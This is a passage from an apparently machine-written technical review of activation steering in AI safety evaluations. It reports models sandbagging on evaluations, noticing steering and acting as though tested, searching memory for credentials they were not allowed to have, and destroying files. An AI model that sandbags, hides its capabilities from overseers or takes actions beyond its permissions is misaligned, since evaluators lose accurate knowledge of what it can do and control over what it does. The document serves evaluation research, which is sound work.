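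Portrayal explains these results poorly, because a model acting out a peaceful character would probably not destroy files. The results are also unlikely to be an artefact of steering, since the same pattern appeared without it. In unsteered transcripts, the positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think, and the negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors were less active. An evaluator who steered only toward anger or hostility might have concluded that emotions make this model safer.

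Strong steering toward misconduct can prevent it. In one transcript, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. The researchers steered it along an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code at a range of relative strengths. Steering against the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Steering toward the feature also made the search less frequent, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. These refusals appeared at strengths well below those at which the text began to degrade.

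In some other settings, moderate steering toward such a feature made the misconduct more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong. Weak steering would then activate the idea of the action, while stronger steering would also trigger guilt or refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented negative emotions, which supports this account, but the similarities were small, at about 0.13 for the top three.

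Refusals, like broken text, lower the measured rate of misconduct, so evaluators should count them separately at every steering strength. A model that refuses under strong steering may still misbehave under weaker steering, so testing only one high strength can miss a real tendency.

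## How can genuine elicitation be told from an artefact?

Steering can raise a behaviour score without revealing anything already present in the unsteered model. The model may have started guessing, steering may have disrupted it in some general way, or the vector may have changed a different trait from the one it was labelled with. Each of these rival explanations predicts a different result in some further test, so an evaluator can check them one at a time. These checks only make sense for a setting whose effect has already been reproduced on fresh prompts, because the highest score in a sweep may be due to chance.

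### Guessing instead of sandbagging

Steering can raise a sandbagging model's accuracy just by making it guess. For the model that scored 0.04 when a prompt looked like an evaluation and 0.85 otherwise, random answers to four-option questions already count as a recovery of 0.26. A simple remedy is to measure recovery from chance instead of from the locked score:

$$R_{\text{chance}} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{honest accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

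Guessing now scores 0, and full recovery still scores 1. If steering raised this model's accuracy to 0.64, $R$ would be 0.74 and $R_{\text{chance}}$ would be 0.65.

The correction matters most when the gap is small. Le and colleagues used reference grafts on models that a prompt had told to answer wrongly. The steered accuracies below follow from the recovery they report:

| Model | Locked | Honest | Steered | $R$ | $R_{\text{chance}}$ |
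|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 91% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 24% | 18% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 43% | Below 0 |

TinyLlama's steered accuracy is no better than guessing, even though its 43% is higher than Llama 2's 24%. Le and colleagues treat TinyLlama's figure as indicative only, because the honest model is itself close to chance. Llama 2's result is not clearly above chance either, since guessing on 100 questions gives 32 or more correct answers about 7% of the time.

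Random directions can also reduce sandbagging slightly. In the model that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning, they recovered 10% of the gap, raising accuracy from 0.04 to about 0.12. This was still well below chance and far below the accuracy the graft achieved.

A model that scores at chance may be guessing, or steering may have unlocked only some of its answers. The model above would also score 0.25 if steering made it answer honestly on 26% of the questions while it kept sandbagging on the rest. The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by asking each question twice, with the options in a different order the second time. A guesser would be right both times on about 6% of the questions (0.25 × 0.25), compared with about 22% for a partly unlocked model if steering unlocks the same questions each time.

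### A general disturbance

Any sufficiently strong steering vector changes what a model writes, so the evaluator has to compare the vector being tested with control vectors. Raj did this for all 109 nonzero settings selected under the capability budgets, using 20 control directions of each kind per setting. One kind, the label-shuffled control, is a CAA vector rebuilt after swapping the positive and negative examples in each pair with probability one half.

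| Control | Average behavioural gain | Settings where CAA clearly beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled CAA vector | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random direction, same off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

The CAA vectors had an average gain of 0.124, so general disturbance explains almost none of that gain. The label-shuffled controls are more puzzling, because their average gain in Llama 3.1 was only 0.003, yet CAA clearly beat them in just 17 of 32 settings. "Clearly beat" means that CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls. Raj treats this comparison as descriptive because 20 directions are too few for a significance test.

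In the SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3 14B against sycophancy at layer 28 and compared the CAA vector with 960 control directions, all at an off-target KL of about 0.10. The behaviour score was the difference between the logits of the two given answers, averaged over 128 questions. The CAA vector raised this score by 4.23.

| Control family (320 each) | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat CAA | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosines with CAA | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
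|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main activation axes | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues set a p-value threshold of 0.01 before seeing the results. The CAA vector passed against both random families but narrowly failed against the shuffled family, where the p-value was (1 + 4) / (1 + 320) = 0.016.

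The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the CAA effect. A study without controls would have credited the whole 4.23 to the concept. Simply subtracting 1.12 would be wrong too, as the reversed vector shows. Steering with the exact negative of the CAA vector changed the score by −3.90. If the effect is the sum of a part that reverses with the sign and a part that does not, these parts are

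$$\frac{4.23 + 3.90}{2} \approx 4.07 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4.23 - 3.90}{2} \approx 0.17$$

Random directions are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so averaging their effects leaves only the part that stays the same when a vector is reversed. Nearly all of the CAA vector's effect instead depends on which way it points, which would not be true of a mere disturbance.

But the effect does not depend on the exact direction. Luo and colleagues grouped the 960 controls by their cosine similarity with the CAA vector:

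| Average cosine with CAA | Effect, as a share of the CAA effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the CAA vector is more than 70 degrees away from it and still produces almost three quarters of its effect. Beating random directions is therefore a weak test, because in thousands of dimensions nearly all of them have a cosine close to zero with the CAA vector. Passing the test shows that the vector is related to the behaviour, but not that it is *the* direction for sycophancy. The groups mix different kinds of control, and the researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the main result. The analysis also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

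### Why shuffled vectors can be near-copies

Shuffling the labels should destroy the contrast between positive and negative examples, and on average it does. Individual shuffled vectors are another matter. Suppose that four pairs all have the same difference, $d$, and that shuffling happens to reverse one of them. The average is

$$\frac{d + d + d - d}{4} = \frac{d}{2}$$

This vector is half as long as $d$ but points the same way, so it becomes an exact copy of $d$ when the evaluator rescales it to match the dose. If shuffling reverses three pairs instead, the rescaled vector is an exact reversal of $d$. The copies and reversals cancel in the average, so a control family can have an average effect near zero and still contain the vector it is supposed to test.

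Real pairs differ from each other, so most shuffled vectors fall somewhere in between. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of their cosines is approximately

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i\left(d_i^{\top}u\right)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\left(\lVert d_i \rVert\right)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the direction of the unshuffled average, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is 1 if all the differences lie along one line and close to 0 if hardly any of their length lies along it. In the audited case, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58.

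Collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. With $n$ pairs, shuffling shrinks both the component along $u$ and the total length by a factor of √n, and the rescaling undoes both reductions. Consistent pairs usually make a better steering vector, but they make this problem worse because shuffling then recreates the vector more often. Luo and colleagues calculated the spread for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all in Qwen models, and found that it ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Between 15% and 48% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5.

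The four shuffled vectors that beat the CAA vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. They were near-copies, so their better results are weak evidence against the original. Luo and colleagues rightly kept the failed verdict because they had fixed the rule in advance, but they interpreted it more narrowly. The same thing probably happened in Raj's study. In Luo and colleagues' study, 4.7% of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9, and at that rate a set of 20 has a 62% chance of including at least one.

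One fix is to reverse exactly half of the pairs, which cancels whatever they all have in common. In a later test, Luo and colleagues reversed eight pairs in every block of 16. A vector for continuing English text in French then passed every comparison in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so it is possible to pass the audit. A vector for removing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. None of the vectors still passed when a sensitivity check slightly relaxed the assumption that the two orders within a pair are interchangeable.

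The full audit also requires the vector to beat the controls on the questions where steering works worst. The anti-sycophancy vector failed this part against all three families of controls. Steering backfired on the seventh-worst of the 128 questions, lowering the score by 1.5. However, nobody knows how often a good vector would pass this part.

Even the comparison of averages can miss real effects. Luo and colleagues built artificial directions with a known cosine to the direction that raises the behaviour score fastest. Only those with a cosine of 0.20 reliably beat all three control families, and the CAA vector's cosine was 0.15. Failing such an audit is therefore weak evidence of an artefact, especially if the researchers haven't checked what size of effect the audit can detect.

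### A broader trait

A vector can pass every comparison with random directions and still have the wrong label. In the pairs used to build the anti-sycophancy vector, the favoured answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". The vector might make the model correct false claims, or it might just make the model oppose the user. Either would raise the score when the user is wrong. Reversing the vector doesn't show which it does, because a reversed opposition vector would make the model agree with the user, which also looks like sycophancy.

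Mirrored prompts distinguish genuine correction from opposition to the user. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user states the right answer. Both correction and opposition should improve the model's answers when the user is wrong, but only opposition should make them worse when the user is right.

The researchers tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scores, one that compared complete answer choices and one that compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and score. When the user was right, steering preserved the score only for Qwen on answer choices. In the other three combinations, the score fell by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the 0.10 the researchers had allowed. Testing only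 wrong users would therefore have made all four look successful. Even in the combination that passed, Qwen's accuracy with wrong users went from 80% to 78%, so the better score did not produce more correct choices.

Human ratings of free text reversed the results from answer choices. Three people rated 1,368 short replies from steered, unsteered and control runs. Steering made DeepSeek, which had failed on answer choices, state the correct fact in 11 more of the 64 cases where the user was wrong, and in two more where the user was right. That looks like genuine correction. Qwen, which had passed on answer choices, improved by only one case where the user was wrong, so it failed in free text.

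The human raters nearly always agreed with one another. An automatic judge agreed with them much less, with an agreement score (macro-F1) of 0.56, when the researchers had required 0.80. Generation stopped after 64 tokens, so the result may not hold for longer replies.

The same approach works for other traits. The evaluator names a broader trait that would produce the same score, then writes prompts where the two traits would produce different answers. If a vector is supposed to bring out deception, for example, the evaluator can check whether the model also gives wrong answers when it has nothing to gain from them. If it does, the vector may have made the model inaccurate rather than deceptive.

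### A misleading metric

The largest difference between a forced-choice score and free text comes from Le and colleagues' test of the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues. A reference graft recovered 89% of the performance gap when measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, and 94% to 99% when the model generated its answer. But the generated text had a coherence of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when the model had the password. Recovery with coherent text was 35%.

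The graft alone does not cause this damage. On plain password-locked models from the same release, text generated with the graft was as coherent as text generated with the password. Circuit breaking disrupts generation whenever the password is absent, and a score based on a single token cannot detect that.

The right figure depends on the claim. The graft adds no information about any particular question, so a recovery of 89% is good evidence that the model still has the knowledge. But it doesn't show that the steered model could use the knowledge to write a working procedure. The coherent figure is the better guide to that ability, which often matters more when assessing dangerous capabilities.

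Evaluators should therefore score the same operating point in both formats and count broken answers as failures. They also need the honest model's coherence for comparison. Some of Le and colleagues' multiple-choice models write an answer letter and then repeat themselves even when unlocked, so low coherence in those models is not evidence that steering has damaged them.

### A model that notices the steering

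Safety evaluators usually assume that a model cannot tell when someone has changed its activations. If it can, it might behave as though it is being tested. Any resulting change in behaviour would be a response to noticing the intervention, even if the vector itself had no relevant effect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard test of whether a model can detect a concept injected into its activations. The researcher builds a vector for a word such as "bread" from the prompt "Tell me about bread", subtracts the average vector for other words, and adds the result to the model's activations. After telling the model that such injections may occur, the researcher asks whether it detects an "injected thought" and what the thought is about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and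 named the right word in about 20% of trials, and almost never reported an injection when there was none.

Detection rises steeply with strength:

| Model | α | Injections reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | About 39% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 2 | 64% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to detect steering | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
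| Gemma 2 9B, trained to detect steering | 1 | 56% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to detect steering | 2 | 94% | 0% |

The Gemma 3 figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and the Gemma 2 figures from *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025). The coefficients are not comparable between the two models. The seven models that Rivera and Africa tested reported at most 8% of injections without special training, and between 43% and 95.5% after it.

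Averaging also obscures large differences between vectors. At α = 4, Gemma 3 detected the vector for trees in 97% of trials and the vector for monuments in none. Even if a model misses one vector at a given strength, an evaluator can't assume it will miss another at the same strength.

A model can have an internal sign of the injection even if it rarely reports one. In Gemma 3, later layers default to the answer "No", and signals from the injection have to suppress that default before the model answers "Yes". Removing the refusal direction makes reports much more common, as the table shows. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found something similar in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which it steered only during an earlier turn of the conversation. Accurate information about how such detection might work raised the rate of reports from 0.3% to 39.9%.

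High rates can also mislead, because steering may just make a model answer "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 words. Averaged over steering strengths, detection ranged from 4% to 54% across layers in Qwen and 4% to 32% in Llama. These figures count only coherent answers.

At many layers, the steered model was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias toward "yes". At layer 30 of Qwen, one of the layers where the effect held up best, strong steering made the model claim to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and say yes to an absurd question about injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so some real detection seems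 to remain.

The models seem to detect mostly that something is unusual. When Qwen named the wrong word, it said "apple" 75% of the time. When the steering stopped before the reply began, Qwen reported an injection about as often, but it named the right word much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. A steered model might therefore detect the interference without being able to identify the behaviour it is meant to elicit.

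It isn't clear how often a model's detection of steering distorts an audit. Most of the detection experiments tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* left that out and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms rose. An ordinary safety test gives the model even less prompting to check for steering.

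Rivera and Africa also tested whether models that detect steering can resist it. They steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after being trained to detect steering than the original versions did, by 4 to 25 percentage points. But the training had weakened the models in other ways. One of them complied with 23% of harmful requests before any steering, up from 1%. The original models also produced more garbled text at high strengths, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. A model that learned to notice steering without being weakened in other ways might respond differently.

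An evaluator can test whether the behaviour appears because the model detects the steering. They can ask the model whether its activations are being altered, at the steering settings they plan to use, along with control questions whose answer is clearly "no". They can then steer with an unrelated vector that the model detects equally often. If detection causes the behaviour, the unrelated vector should produce it too. Another useful control is to tell the unsteered model that someone may be altering its activations, which introduces the suspicion without the vector.

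### Positive evidence and its limits

Ruling out artefacts is only half of the case for elicitation, and some results support it more directly.

An effect at low strength is some evidence of genuine elicitation, because the text is still normal, the control directions have little effect and the model is less likely to detect the steering. It suggests that the unsteered model was already close to the behaviour. But a vector can also introduce a topic at low strength, especially if the evaluator built it from examples of that topic. Elicitation can also be genuine when low strengths have no effect. For example, the password-locked Qwen2.5 1.5B gained little accuracy until the graft had moved its coordinate more than halfway to the honest value.

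Success on new questions shows that a steering vector's effect is more than a fit to the questions used to build it. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about natural-language processing and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. The behaviour moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and did so reliably in nine. Where a vector clearly worked on its own kind of question, about half of the gain typically carried over to the other kind.

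Luo and colleagues had less success with a new set of factual claims. They built new vectors from 512 examples and tested them on 1,024 others. The score for resisting the user's false claims improved in Qwen3 14B and got worse in Gemma 3 27B. DeepSeek failed Luo and colleagues' test on this score, and all three models failed it on accuracy.

Success on new questions is nearly conclusive evidence that steering has elicited a genuine capability. It is much weaker evidence of a genuine tendency, such as making threats, because a vector that introduces the threats itself will probably do so on new prompts too.

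Steering an honest model tests whether the intervention causes damage. Le and colleagues applied their grafts to password-locked models that had been given the password, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. A graft passes this test more easily than an added vector does, because it sets the coordinate to its average honest value, which is roughly the value the coordinate already has in an honest model. An intervention that does nothing would also pass, so the same graft must also have a large effect on the locked model.

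For a tendency, the matching control is a model that lacks the behaviour. If researchers trained a secret loyalty into a model, they can steer the version from before that training with the same vector at the same relative strength. If the loyalty appears just as readily in that version, the vector supplied it. An auditor of an ordinary model rarely has a version known to lack the behaviour, although an earlier checkpoint may give some indication.

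The most persuasive evidence that a behaviour is genuine is that another method also elicits it, because an artefact of steering should not appear without steering. Grafting and fine-tuning recovered similar shares of the withheld capability in all eleven of Le and colleagues' password-locked models. Training on a few answers is unlikely to teach a model hundreds of unrelated facts, so the two results support each other. Fine-tuning is much weaker evidence that a harmful tendency was already present, since a small amount of training on insecure code can create one.

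An ordinary prompt that produces the behaviour without steering is better evidence still, provided that it doesn't request or supply the behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as possessing a capability if such a prompt exists. For a tendency, the prompt should describe a realistic situation with a motive or an opportunity, rather than ask the model to play a villain. Steering can help to find these situations by showing which ones need the least steering strength to produce the behaviour. Failing to find a prompt doesn't show that the behaviour is an artefact, because the trigger may be as arbitrary as a password.

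A claim that steering elicited a capability should therefore rest on accuracy well above chance on new questions, at a setting where matched control directions fail. If the claim is about what the model could do in practice, the output must also be coherent. For a claim that the model has a tendency, the behaviour should appear in situations that give the model a reason for it, persist under mirrored prompts that would expose a broader trait, and be rarer under equally strong and equally noticeable control vectors. It should also occur at least occasionally without steering. Until someone has observed that, it is safer to conclude only that steering can produce the behaviour.
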